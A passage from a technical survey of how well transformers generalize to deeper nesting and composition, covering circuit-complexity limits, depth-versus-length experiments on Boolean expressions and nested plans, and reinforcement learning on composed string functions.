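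A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. These circuits can imitate the way attention averages values across positions, and a longer input does not add layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that this limit holds even if the transformer's width, the number of values it stores for each token, grows polynomially with input length. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each value grows only logarithmically, and it uses an idealized form of attention that attends equally to the best-matching tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results depend mainly on numeric precision and the number of layers, and hardly at all on width or the type of attention.

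Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC¹, which means that the problem is in NC¹ and that a simple translation turns any other problem in NC¹ into a formula to evaluate. A machine that could evaluate every formula could therefore solve every problem in NC¹. The translation works because writing out an NC¹ circuit as a formula preserves its logarithmic depth and keeps its size polynomial. So the hard formulas don't have to be very deep for their length, as long as they branch enough.

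One pass through a fixed number of layers therefore cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves this for transformers that use rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order. The result also applies to nested arithmetic, because a model that could evaluate every arithmetic expression could also evaluate every Boolean formula. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) translates formulas into arithmetic by writing true as 1, false as 0, "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as a × b, and "a or b" as 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b).

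Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ appears to be still open in early December 2026. AI systems have recently solved several old problems in complexity theory, including the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the results announced up to 25 November, which do not include an answer to this question. A proof that the classes differ would make the limit on transformers unconditional, while a proof that they are equal would remove this particular obstacle.

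Either way, the limit concerns formulas of unlimited length that the model receives as input. It doesn't prevent a transformer from applying a refund policy with three facts, or one with 30. It also doesn't apply to a fixed formula of limited depth, which a developer could in principle build into the weights, one level per layer. A general assistant is closer to the case the limit covers, because it has to read whatever rule the user writes.

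### Nesting of limited depth

Transformers can handle nesting up to a fixed depth. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed a transformer with D + 1 layers that recognizes correctly matched brackets of several kinds, nested up to D levels deep. Five layers are therefore enough for four levels of brackets, although checking that brackets match is easier than evaluating the rule inside them.

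A limit on depth also makes evaluation easier. If a rule has at most four levels, a reader can work through it from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, keeping one unfinished result for each open level. Problems that need only fixed memory are called regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer for each regular language, using 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for any regular language on inputs of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for up to about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they leave out the rounding. A transformer may handle longer inputs if the problem has a shortcut.

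Brackets of a single kind are an example of such a shortcut. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies C-RASP, a variant of RASP, the programming language Bruns used for the COGS sentences. C-RASP programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. A string such as (()()) is correctly matched if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if no beginning of the string has more closing brackets than opening ones. The second condition needs one count inside another, because the program has to count the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, so the program has a depth of two.

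Yang and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs of depth k recognize the same strings as transformers with k layers, provided the transformers round their numbers in a certain way and have no position encodings. So a two-layer transformer of this type can check a single kind of bracket nested to any depth. Counting each kind separately would not be enough to check several kinds of bracket, because it would accept the wrongly matched string ([)].

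Adding layers does let transformers handle tasks with more dependent steps. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer of this type with k layers can recognize strings made of k + 2 alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabbba" for three blocks, but not strings with k + 3 blocks. They then trained transformers with one to ten layers and tested how well they generalized to longer strings. One layer gave 100% accuracy on three blocks and 22% on four, while four layers gave 100% on six and 49% on seven. Larger cases matched the theorem less closely. Ten layers gave only 62% on twelve blocks, although the theorem shows that ten layers are enough. These strings contain no brackets or clauses, so the need for more layers comes from the dependence between blocks, not from visible nesting.

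Nested functions have a similar requirement. According to Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a transformer with k layers would have to be impractically wide to apply k + 1 functions one after another, while a transformer with one more layer could do it with modest width. An extra layer can therefore help more than a lot of extra width, at least when the problem has no shortcut.

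### Adding more steps

One way to evaluate longer formulas is to let the number of layers grow slowly with the input. A looped transformer can do this by running the same block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows as log₂ n, where n is the input length, doubling the input adds only one repetition. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, combine looping with padding, which adds blank tokens to the input as working space. With padding alone, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Adding logarithmic looping lets it evaluate all Boolean formulas.

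Chain of thought also adds steps, but the model writes down one result at a time. Each of the two eight-fact formulas would therefore take seven written results, although one has depth seven and the other only three. The written reasoning grows with the number of operators, while looping can use fewer steps for the balanced tree because it is shallower. Calling the model separately on the inner parts of a task also adds steps.

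A very short chain of thought does not help in the same way as looping. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer still cannot solve anything outside TC⁰ if the number of tokens it writes is proportional to log n. For a formula with 1,024 facts, ten steps of looping could evaluate the ten levels of a balanced tree, but a few dozen written tokens would not generally be enough. This comparison describes how the two methods scale, so it doesn't give the exact number of tokens a model needs for a particular rule.

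### From possible to learned

These theorems show whether some setting of a transformer's weights can do a task, but not whether training will find those weights or whether a model trained on shallow examples will succeed on deeper ones. For example, a transformer can represent the solution in Bruns's program for COGS, but ordinary training did not find it.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds a solution to a task as hard as formula evaluation (both are complete for NC¹). The model has to track the order of five items through a series of shuffles. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, then measured how many shuffles each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Their fitted line implies about 23 shuffles for six layers and about 310 for 24. Each doubling of the number of shuffles took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their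 theoretical construction. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles.

This experiment shows that training can find solutions that use extra layers efficiently. It doesn't test generalization beyond the training data, because the training sequences were as long as the longest test sequences. The type of training matters too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can lead a transformer to reason step by step, but only with the right training data.

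*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the RASP-generalization conjecture, a rule of thumb for when transformers succeed on inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues expect success when a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is a short program in a restricted version of RASP, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. The reasoning is that training tends to find the simplest program that fits the examples. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) connects program size to model size for the related language C-RASP. The number of layers matches the program's depth, and each variable in the program takes at most about two units of width.

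The condition on training data matters especially for nesting. For example, the COGS training sentences fit both a general rule and one limited to two levels, and the limited program may be simpler. The existence of a general program therefore isn't enough to predict success on deeper sentences. The conjecture also concerns length, not depth as such, and it has no general proof. Experiments by Yang and colleagues support part of it, since the number of layers in the C-RASP solution predicted well which transformers generalized.

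### Interchangeable fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, approach the same problem from the training data. They consider functions with two steps, written f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). For example, a shop might use an item and the place of purchase to choose a return category, then use that category and the type of customer to decide the result. Suppose that a model sees only the inputs and the final result:

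| Item | Place of purchase | Customer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | online | member | refund |
| toaster | in store | member | refund |
| kettle | online | guest | store credit |
| toaster | in store | guest | not in training |

The first two rows suggest that "kettle, online" and "toaster, in store" are interchangeable, because they lead to the same result for the same type of customer. By substituting one for the other in the third row, the model can predict store credit for the missing case without ever seeing the return category. One matching result could be a coincidence, since two different categories might both allow refunds for members. Matching results for more customer types would make the inference safer.

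Chang and colleagues define the coverage of the training data as the set of inputs that such substitutions can reach from it. According to their coverage principle, a model that generalizes only by substitution has no reliable basis for its answers outside this set. This is nearly true by definition, so the important empirical question is whether transformers generalize only by substitution.

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on functions defined by random tables over 50 tokens, which left no other pattern to exploit. The models learned to answer unfamiliar combinations within the coverage, and learned fastest where the evidence for substitution was strongest. When a test case needed an entry from either table that had never appeared in training, accuracy stayed at 2%, the same as guessing.

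In these experiments, doubling the number of tokens multiplied the required training data by about 4.8 for two-step functions and by about 6 for three-step functions. Models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters showed the same growth. Training the models to write out intermediate results reduced the factor for three steps to about 3.4, and the data requirement then grew at almost the same rate for functions with two, three and five steps. This supports the idea that written steps turn a nested task into a series of simpler ones.

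Models have further difficulty when the same fact matters at two steps. Suppose where an item was bought determines its return category and also directly affects the final result. "Kettle, online" and "toaster, in store" are then no longer interchangeable, even if they belong to the same category. In a version of the experiment with this structure, a model reached 96% accuracy only after 36,000 passes through a training set that included most possible combinations. Writing out intermediate results helped but did not fully solve the problem. Policies often have this structure, as when a purchase date determines both whether a warranty applies and which exception to it is valid.

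The coverage principle doesn't predict that models will generalize to deeper nesting. It is defined for inputs of a fixed length, and replacing one fragment with another of the same length never adds a level. To generalize to greater depth, a model needs some other mechanism, such as reusing the same operation at every level. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do this, or might learn general properties of a function, for example that the order of two inputs doesn't matter. Random tables lack most such regularities, so failure on them doesn't imply failure on ordinary rules.

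### Different instructions with the same effect

A test can overestimate compositional generalization if its new instructions have the same effect as familiar ones. "Not (old or opened)" and "(not old) and (not opened)" use different operators but accept the same orders. A model that learned the first could answer the second correctly by recognizing a familiar function, without working out the new combination.

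Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this composition equivalence. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, to strings of six letters. Each operation acts on the result of the previous one, so each sequence is a nested function whose depth equals the sequence's length. Some models learned only from final outputs, and others also from the output of each step. The test sequences did not appear in training.

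When the operations were six random one-to-one tables, no two sequences had the same effect. Models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on new sequences, even those with just two operations, while models trained on every step were nearly perfect. With the string operations, where many sequences are equivalent or nearly so, models trained only on final outputs often did well. Pruthi and colleagues therefore treated sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1% of strings, and put equivalent sequences all in the training set or all in the test set. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training set and 70% when every test sequence had one. When they raised the threshold for equivalence to 95% of strings, accuracy on the supposedly new functions was 84%, evidently because partial equivalents remained on both sides of the split.

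Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which here means how closely the training and test sets match in where each operation appears and which operations are neighbors. For example, a model that always sorts first in training may not learn to sort third. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions of the operations in training and testing became less alike. Models trained on every step were more robust, but their accuracy also fell.

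Changing the number of operations also reduced accuracy, even when the test sequences were shorter than those in training. Greater depth cannot explain the drop on shorter sequences. The researchers padded short sequences with operations that do nothing, so changing the length also changed where the other operations appeared. A similar change in position could explain part of the decline on longer sequences, so tests of depth need to control for position.

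The same issue affects larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Accuracy improved substantially when the training set included other implementations of the functions in the test, but only slightly when those functions were new. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect, so the model wasn't relying on names alone. However, the programs also differed in length and structure, so other explanations are possible. The study tested only sequences and real programs, and did not separately examine rules that branch, as the balanced formula does.

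## Laboratory tests that separate depth from length

Formal expressions are easier to control than sentences. A researcher can arrange the same operators in a deep chain or a shallow tree, or make an expression longer without nesting it more deeply. A short program can compute the correct answers. If the researcher also trains a small transformer from scratch on such expressions, they know exactly what the model has been trained on.

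### Boolean expressions

Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained GPT-2, a small transformer, to decide whether Boolean expressions are true or false. Each operator comes after the parts it applies to, so "1 0 1 AND OR" means "1 or (0 and 1)", where 1 is true and 0 is false. Length is the number of operators and depth is the number of nested levels, so this expression has a length and a depth of two. "1 1 OR 1 0 AND AND", which means "(1 or 1) and (1 and 0)", has a length of three but still a depth of two.

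The training expressions had at most five operators, so they had at most five levels. The table gives part of the results. Some cells are empty because an expression can't have more levels than operators. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| 6 | | 64% | 54% | 53% | 54% | 53% |
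| 7 | | | 48% | 53% | 51% | 53% |

At a fixed length, the correlation between depth and accuracy averages −0.92, where −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as depth increases. At a fixed depth, the correlation between length and accuracy averages only −0.21. Zhiyuan He concludes that depth is a far greater challenge than length.

Depth clearly affects accuracy in these results, but so does length. Averaged over expressions with 7 to 13 operators, accuracy is 71% at depth 4, 61% at depth 5, 56% at depth 6 and 52% at depth 7. At depth 4, which the training data included, accuracy drops from 100% to 66% as the number of operators rises from 5 to 8, a larger drop than between any two depths at the same length.

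This is hard to see in the correlations. The published correlation for length leaves out the expressions with five operators, where accuracy is highest. Including them changes the average from −0.21 to about −0.41. A correlation also measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but accuracy falls steeply just past the training length and then levels off. The correlations for depth use only three or four points each, so almost any steady decline gives a value near −1.

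The table also has no expressions that exceed the training depth but not the training length, because six levels need at least six operators. With exactly six operators, accuracy is 86% at depth 4, 82% at depth 5 and 64% at depth 6, which suggests that exceeding the training depth causes an extra drop in accuracy. With seven operators, however, the largest drop is between depths 4 and 5, both of which occurred in training.

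### Short expressions with unfamiliar depth

In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton to decide whether a string such as "id + id × id" or "((id))" is a legal arithmetic expression. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all repeatedly apply the same small learned rule to their immediate neighbors. The training strings had at most 12 tokens, and few of the legal ones had two or more levels of brackets.

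The automaton got every test string up to 1,000 tokens long right when the legal expressions were flat, but it failed on purely nested expressions with two or more levels. Length can't explain the failure, because "((id))" has only five tokens. Wei then raised the share of expressions with two to four levels to about 30% of the training data. After that, the same design handled ten levels of pure nesting, and seven levels in expressions that were also longer.

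Training that improved generalization to greater depth weakened generalization to greater length, and vice versa. A transformer of similar size showed the same trade-off. For these small systems, generalizing to greater depth and to greater length were separate skills, and changing the training data was enough to shift the balance between them.

In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), small transformers trained on nested parentheses seemed to master the rules at shallow depth but did not handle deeper nesting reliably. Similarly, a language model had trouble with deeply nested arithmetic expressions but correctly solved shallow ones that contained more terms.

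### Nested plans of constant length

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept length constant and varied only the nesting. Their theory assumes that one pass through L layers can resolve nesting only up to a depth of α × L, where α is a constant that depends on the task. The limits from complexity theory motivate this assumption but don't determine how many levels each layer can resolve. They derive a minimum error rate for nesting deeper than α × L. If this threshold limited the models in practice, a model with 12 layers should handle about six times the depth of a model with two.

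The test material consists of plans with 48 subgoals of eight types. An opening bracket starts a subgoal and a closing bracket ends it, as in this small plan:

(a (b )b (c )c )a

The model reads the plan from left to right and must predict the type at each closing bracket. At the first one, the answer is b, because b is the most recent subgoal still open. To build a plan of depth d, the researchers nest d subgoals in a single chain and attach the rest at random, no deeper than d. Plans have 194 tokens at every depth, and the model solves a plan only if it gets all 48 types right.

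The average distance between an opening bracket and its closing bracket still grows with depth, because deeper plans put more subgoals inside others. This is hard to avoid, since a subgoal that contains more has to stay open longer.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with two, four, eight and 12 layers, as well as a wider two-layer model with about as many parameters as the 12-layer one. They used two methods of encoding token positions and four limits on training depth, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 120 runs. They found the greatest depth at which each model solved at least half of the plans in a single call, with the whole plan as input.

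| Deepest training plans | Greatest depth solved in one call |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

These ranges cover the 114 runs from combinations that reliably learned the training depths. Within each row, the number of layers, the width and the position encoding made no systematic difference. The other six runs used the wide two-layer model with one of the encodings, and most never reliably solved even two levels.

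The experiment does not rule out a limit set by the number of layers. But two-layer models trained on eight levels solved at least nine, so α would have to be at least 4.5 levels per layer for this task. A 12-layer model would then reach its threshold at 54 levels or more, and a plan with 48 subgoals cannot have that many. The models failed long before that, so the limit came from their training rather than their number of layers.

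Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by splitting deep plans into shallower ones. With a limit of two levels per call, a plan that nests a, b, c and d becomes three separate inputs:

(a (b )b )a
(b (c )c )b
(c (d )d )c

In the 114 runs, splitting raised the average success rate on plans too deep for one call from at most 4% to at least 98.7%. Models trained on eight levels were tested on plans up to 40 levels deep. Models trained on two levels needed about 21 calls per deep plan, while those trained on eight needed fewer than five.

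Splitting succeeded because every call stayed within the trained depth, although the total number of subgoals did not shrink. However, a program did the splitting, and it had to know which opening bracket each closing bracket matched. Knowing this nearly solves the task, since the program could have copied the type from the opening bracket. The result is good evidence about why the models failed, but it doesn't show that a model could find the right way to split a plan by itself.

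A related experiment shows that the problem lies in the weights that training produces. Richard (2024), in *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, studied how models complete unfinished strings of parentheses. Richard derived one model's weights from a formula and proved that it completes such strings at any depth. Transformers trained in the usual way needed many examples to do well even close to their training depth, and they failed at depths further from it.

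### What more layers add

Zhiyuan He argues that the failures on Boolean expressions occur because each layer of a transformer can process only one level of nesting. Zhiyuan He looked for evidence of this by applying the model's final output step to its internal state after each layer to get a provisional answer. For a true expression of depth 2, the six-layer model's score for "true" was already 0.78 after two layers. For true expressions of depths 3, 4 and 5, the answer became clear only after layer five.

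The published scores support the claim that deeper expressions take more layers to settle than very shallow ones, but not the stronger claim that the model resolves one level per layer. If it did, the answer at depth 3 should have been clear after layer 3, but its score was only 0.68 at that point and fell to 0.52 after the next layer. The scores also cover only one or two expressions per depth. A longer expression of the same depth gave almost the same scores, as one would expect if the model worked on separate branches at the same time.

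Zhiyuan He tested two models with four layers and two with eight, all trained on at most five levels of nesting, and found differences of no more than 1% at any depth up to 10. If each layer handled one level, the eight-layer models should have done better at depths 6, 7 and 8. He takes the result as a sign of a basic limit in the transformer design, but the models' shared training depth explains it at least as well.

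Other experiments gave similar results. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on nested calculations with digits, using operations such as adding two results or taking the larger one. The model filled in the value of every operation, starting with the innermost ones. After training on depths 1 to 5, it got all the values right in 99.6% of expressions at depth 5 but only 33.0% at depth 6, even though it had more layers than the expressions had levels.

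*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tested models on questions that require several facts in sequence. Standard transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers often handled more steps within the training range than a 4-layer model did, but they failed on questions with more steps than any in training. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, on a number puzzle that requires search, the best scores with 12, 24 and 48 layers were within one percentage point of each other.

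These results don't conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling experiment, in which extra layers helped considerably, because its models did not have to extrapolate. Extra layers can let a model learn harder problems, but the small models tested beyond their training depth mostly had more layers than they needed.

Repeating the same layers helps more than stacking different ones. A transformer with separate layers may learn to handle the third level in one layer and the fourth in another, so no layer is trained for the ninth. A repeated layer has to perform an operation that works at several levels. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) gives a hand-built example, in which one layer counts brackets to find the deepest parts of an expression, evaluates them all at once, and repeats the process on the shorter expression that remains.

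Training can find solutions that work at greater depths than those in the training data, at least up to a point. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a transformer with a repeated block on Boolean expressions of depths 1 to 8. The model's accuracy stayed above 90% up to depth 14 and declined gradually beyond that. These expressions also get longer as they get deeper, so the model had to handle greater depth and greater length together.

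### Errors in propositional logic

A 2025 workshop paper, *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, compares general language models with small ones trained from scratch, using expressions in propositional logic. The general models struggled with deep nesting even after fine-tuning and when they could reason at length or review their own answers. Small mistakes spread through the nested steps and made the final result wrong. Of the models trained from scratch, the larger ones with a lot of training data could handle expressions nested slightly deeper than those they were trained on, but they did not find compact shortcuts that would have solved the problem perfectly.

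Zhiyuan He's results are similar. An expression with seven operators and seven levels must be a chain, which a model could solve by starting from the outermost operator. The model still scored 48% on these chains, no better than guessing, so it had evidently not learned this shortcut.

Random errors alone would not explain why deeper Boolean expressions were harder than shallow ones of the same length. Errors accumulate with the number of steps a model has to get right, and that number can grow without added depth. If errors are independent, a chain and a balanced tree of seven operators are equally likely to be free of mistakes. Later operators can also cancel a mistake. In "(a and b) or c", a wrong value for "a and b" doesn't matter when c is true. An error deep in a chain has to pass through more operators than one in a balanced tree, so it has more chances to be cancelled.

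A mistake is more likely to make the final answer wrong in arithmetic than in Boolean expressions, because adding a correct number to a wrong one always gives a wrong result. Zhiyuan He also trained transformers on three-digit arithmetic nested at most five levels deep, and their accuracy was close to zero by depth 8. Accuracy on Boolean expressions was still 51.8% at depth 12, but only because guessing between two answers is right half the time.

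The workshop paper also reports that depth generalization improved when a program parsed each expression into a tree and had the model work through it piece by piece. Accuracy was lower than the near-perfect results on split plans. One likely reason is that each logical result feeds into the next step, whereas a wrong type in one part of a plan does not change the correct answers for the other parts.

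### Intermediate results inside models

A model may solve a nested task g(f(x)) by computing f(x) and then applying g, or it may have learned a direct route from x to the final answer. A correct answer alone doesn't show which it did. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for both processes in pretrained language models. In one of their tasks, the model must translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, it must give the birth year of a film's director.

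They first confirmed that models often fail to combine two steps they can do separately. Llama 3 with three billion parameters failed on the combined question in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do each step separately, depending on the task. Across four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model from the same period that reasons before it answers. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that testing each step separately can overestimate performance on the combination.

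To find out how the models reached their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states after each layer, much as Zhiyuan He did. In the translation task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the birth year appeared without any detectable sign of the director. Most examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate value or almost none.

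Models could be accurate with either method, and the strength of the intermediate value accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks. The choice of method depended more on how the model represented the words. When the final answers lay in roughly the same direction and at the same distance from the inputs in the model's internal space, the model tended to go directly from input to answer. This pattern accounted for about 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate value appeared.

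Khandelwal and Pavlick expect models that compute the intermediate value to generalize better to new combinations, but they did not test this. The expectation is plausible because a model that finds a film's director in order to give the director's birth year can reuse that result when asked for the director's nationality, whereas a direct mapping from films to birth years doesn't help with the new question. Their method also can't detect every form in which a model might store a value, although a second decoding method and direct changes to the internal states supported their findings.

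*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) offers further evidence against the idea that each layer handles one level of nesting. Liu trained six-layer models on sequences from a grammar that applies rules at several levels, and measured how differently each layer attends to tokens with different places in the hierarchy. Most of this specialization was in the first two layers of models that read from left to right, but it was strongest in the last layer of models that see the whole sequence at once. These scores measure attention, so they don't show where the model computes a particular result.

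An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a number that measures how compositional a model's internal states are. They take the model's internal vectors for a part, such as "jump", and for a whole, such as "jump twice". They then train a simple function to predict the vector for the whole from the vector for the part. The average size of its mistakes is the homomorphism error:

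homomorphism error = average distance between h(jump twice) and F(h(jump))

Here h gives the model's internal vector and F is the learned function for "twice". A low error means that "twice" changes the vectors of different actions in a consistent way. The study uses commands similar to those in SCAN, with two actions in most training sets and five to 12 in the tests.

In one experiment, An and Du inserted meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands. As the number of these words rose from zero to 15, accuracy on the longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error for words like "twice" rose about sixfold. A curve fitted to these results accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accuracy varied little and the added noise could have caused both changes separately.

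An and Du then trained models to keep the error low, which is a more direct test. Accuracy improved modestly (p = 0.023 over five random seeds). In this version, however, the function receives the vectors for both "jump" and "twice", and its target is their average. The function could reach zero error by averaging, whatever the model had learned about "twice", so it is unclear why the training helped.

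Homomorphism error predicted generalization in this setting, but the test commands were longer sequences of actions, not more deeply nested ones. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had little effect on the error or accuracy. Whether the measure predicts generalization to deeper nesting is still unknown.

### Comparison with ReCOGS

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the failure on deep COGS sentences to output length, because longer outputs need positions and variable numbers that never occur in training. The same explanation fits part of the Boolean results. An expression with five operators has at most 11 symbols, and GPT-2 normally learns a separate vector for each position. Vectors for later positions would have had no useful training, which could explain why accuracy at depth 4 falls sharply just beyond five operators.

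Input length can't explain the results on the nested plans, which use the same eight types and the same 194 positions at every depth. It also can't explain why Wei's automaton failed on a five-token expression after succeeding on flat expressions of 1,000 tokens. Training on long inputs did not enable these systems to handle nesting.

The kind of nesting probably explains some of the disagreement. In the COGS depth tests, a model can finish each phrase before it starts the next, so once length is no longer an obstacle, handling more phrases mostly means repeating a familiar step. In a nested plan, every outer subgoal stays open until the inner ones have closed, so each added level gives the model one more subgoal to track. Center-embedded sentences have the same structure, and the general models failed on the deep ones in SLOG regardless of output length.

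Both lines of research nevertheless point to gaps in the training data. Wu and colleagues improved COGS scores by adding long training examples that were no more deeply nested. For the plans, models trained on deeper examples could solve deeper ones, while extra model layers made no consistent difference.

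## Training language models on shallow compositions

Small transformers trained from scratch learn only from the examples researchers give them, and most fail on tests that are slightly deeper than those examples. Pretraining exposes a language model to far more, including instructions, program code and many kinds of worked calculations. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. A developer who needs a model to follow rules with four nested clauses might hope that training it on rules with two is enough, since those are easier to write and check. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this idea and reached conflicting conclusions, especially about what reinforcement learning can add.

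### Pass@k and the reward signal

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at a problem give different answers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@64 of about 47% and a pass@1000 above 99.9%.

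Two models with the same average accuracy of 5% can have very different pass@64 scores. If a model always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the others, its pass@64 is also 5%. If it solves every problem 5% of the time, its pass@64 is about 96%. A high pass@k shows that a model can solve many problems in at least one of k attempts, not that it is reliable. Pass@1 matters more to a shop that uses a model to decide refunds, because the shop gets one decision per customer and has no answer key for choosing among 64.

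Pass@k became important in a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning were clearly better than their base models at pass@1, but their lead shrank as k grew. This suggested to skeptics that training had only made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

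Most experiments on composition use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers the same problem several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no correct one. Reinforcement learning on deep compositions can therefore fail just because the model never produces a correct answer.

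### From two nested functions to four

Yuan and colleagues gave meaningless names to 25 functions that edit strings of letters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks. To work out func_15(func_16(aab)), a model has to shorten "aab" to "ab" and then write «a»«b». Depth and length are both the number of functions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

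In the first of two training stages, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the function definitions and had it write out solutions to single-function problems. They kept the correct solutions and trained the model to reproduce them without the definitions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. This made the model memorize what each function does. In the second stage, the prompts included only function names, and the researchers trained the model on one group of functions and tested it on the other. The tests therefore used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but had not practiced combining in the second.

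Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at depth 2 and near zero from depth 3 onward. Adding compositions of two functions to the training raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at depth 3 and from 1% to about 15% at depth 4. Accuracy was only a few percent at depth 5 and at most about 2% at depth 6.

These gains are real but fall well short of what reliable composition would give. If the model applied each function correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve most problems at depth 4. The last column of the table gives the accuracy per function that would produce the measured result.

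| Depth | Expected at 90% per function | Measured | Implied accuracy per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | about 30% | 67% |
| 4 | 66% | about 15% | 62% |

The model's errors help explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before training on compositions, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers and misread its structure in more than a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it never ignored the composition, and most of its errors were within a single function. The model had learned the procedure for nested functions but didn't carry out the individual steps reliably enough. The strings may also get harder to edit as functions add symbols to them, so 90% is probably too high an estimate for the later steps.

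Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems did much worse, reaching 15% at depth 2 and never exceeding 2.6% at depth 3. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) found a similar outcome with ordinary sentences in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to transform sentences, for example by making them passive or turning them into questions. The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right, but it got none exactly right on pairs of transformations that it had not seen together. When the prompt supplied the result of the first transformation, it still got only 4.9% exactly right. Only one familiar step remained in that case, so the model had probably learned each pair as a separate task. The training set was small, with about 500 examples per pair, but this was a failure of systematicity at a familiar depth.

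Yuan and colleagues also found that the effect of extra attempts on the lead from reinforcement learning depended on depth. The lead shrank at depths 1 and 2, where the starting model already solved many problems if it could try often enough. But at depth 5 it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They conclude that the skeptical studies had mostly tested problems that the original models could already solve.

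The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on composed string functions, with no Countdown puzzles, raised this to 35%, but accuracy on four-number puzzles was still only about 6%. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

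### Programs that need every step

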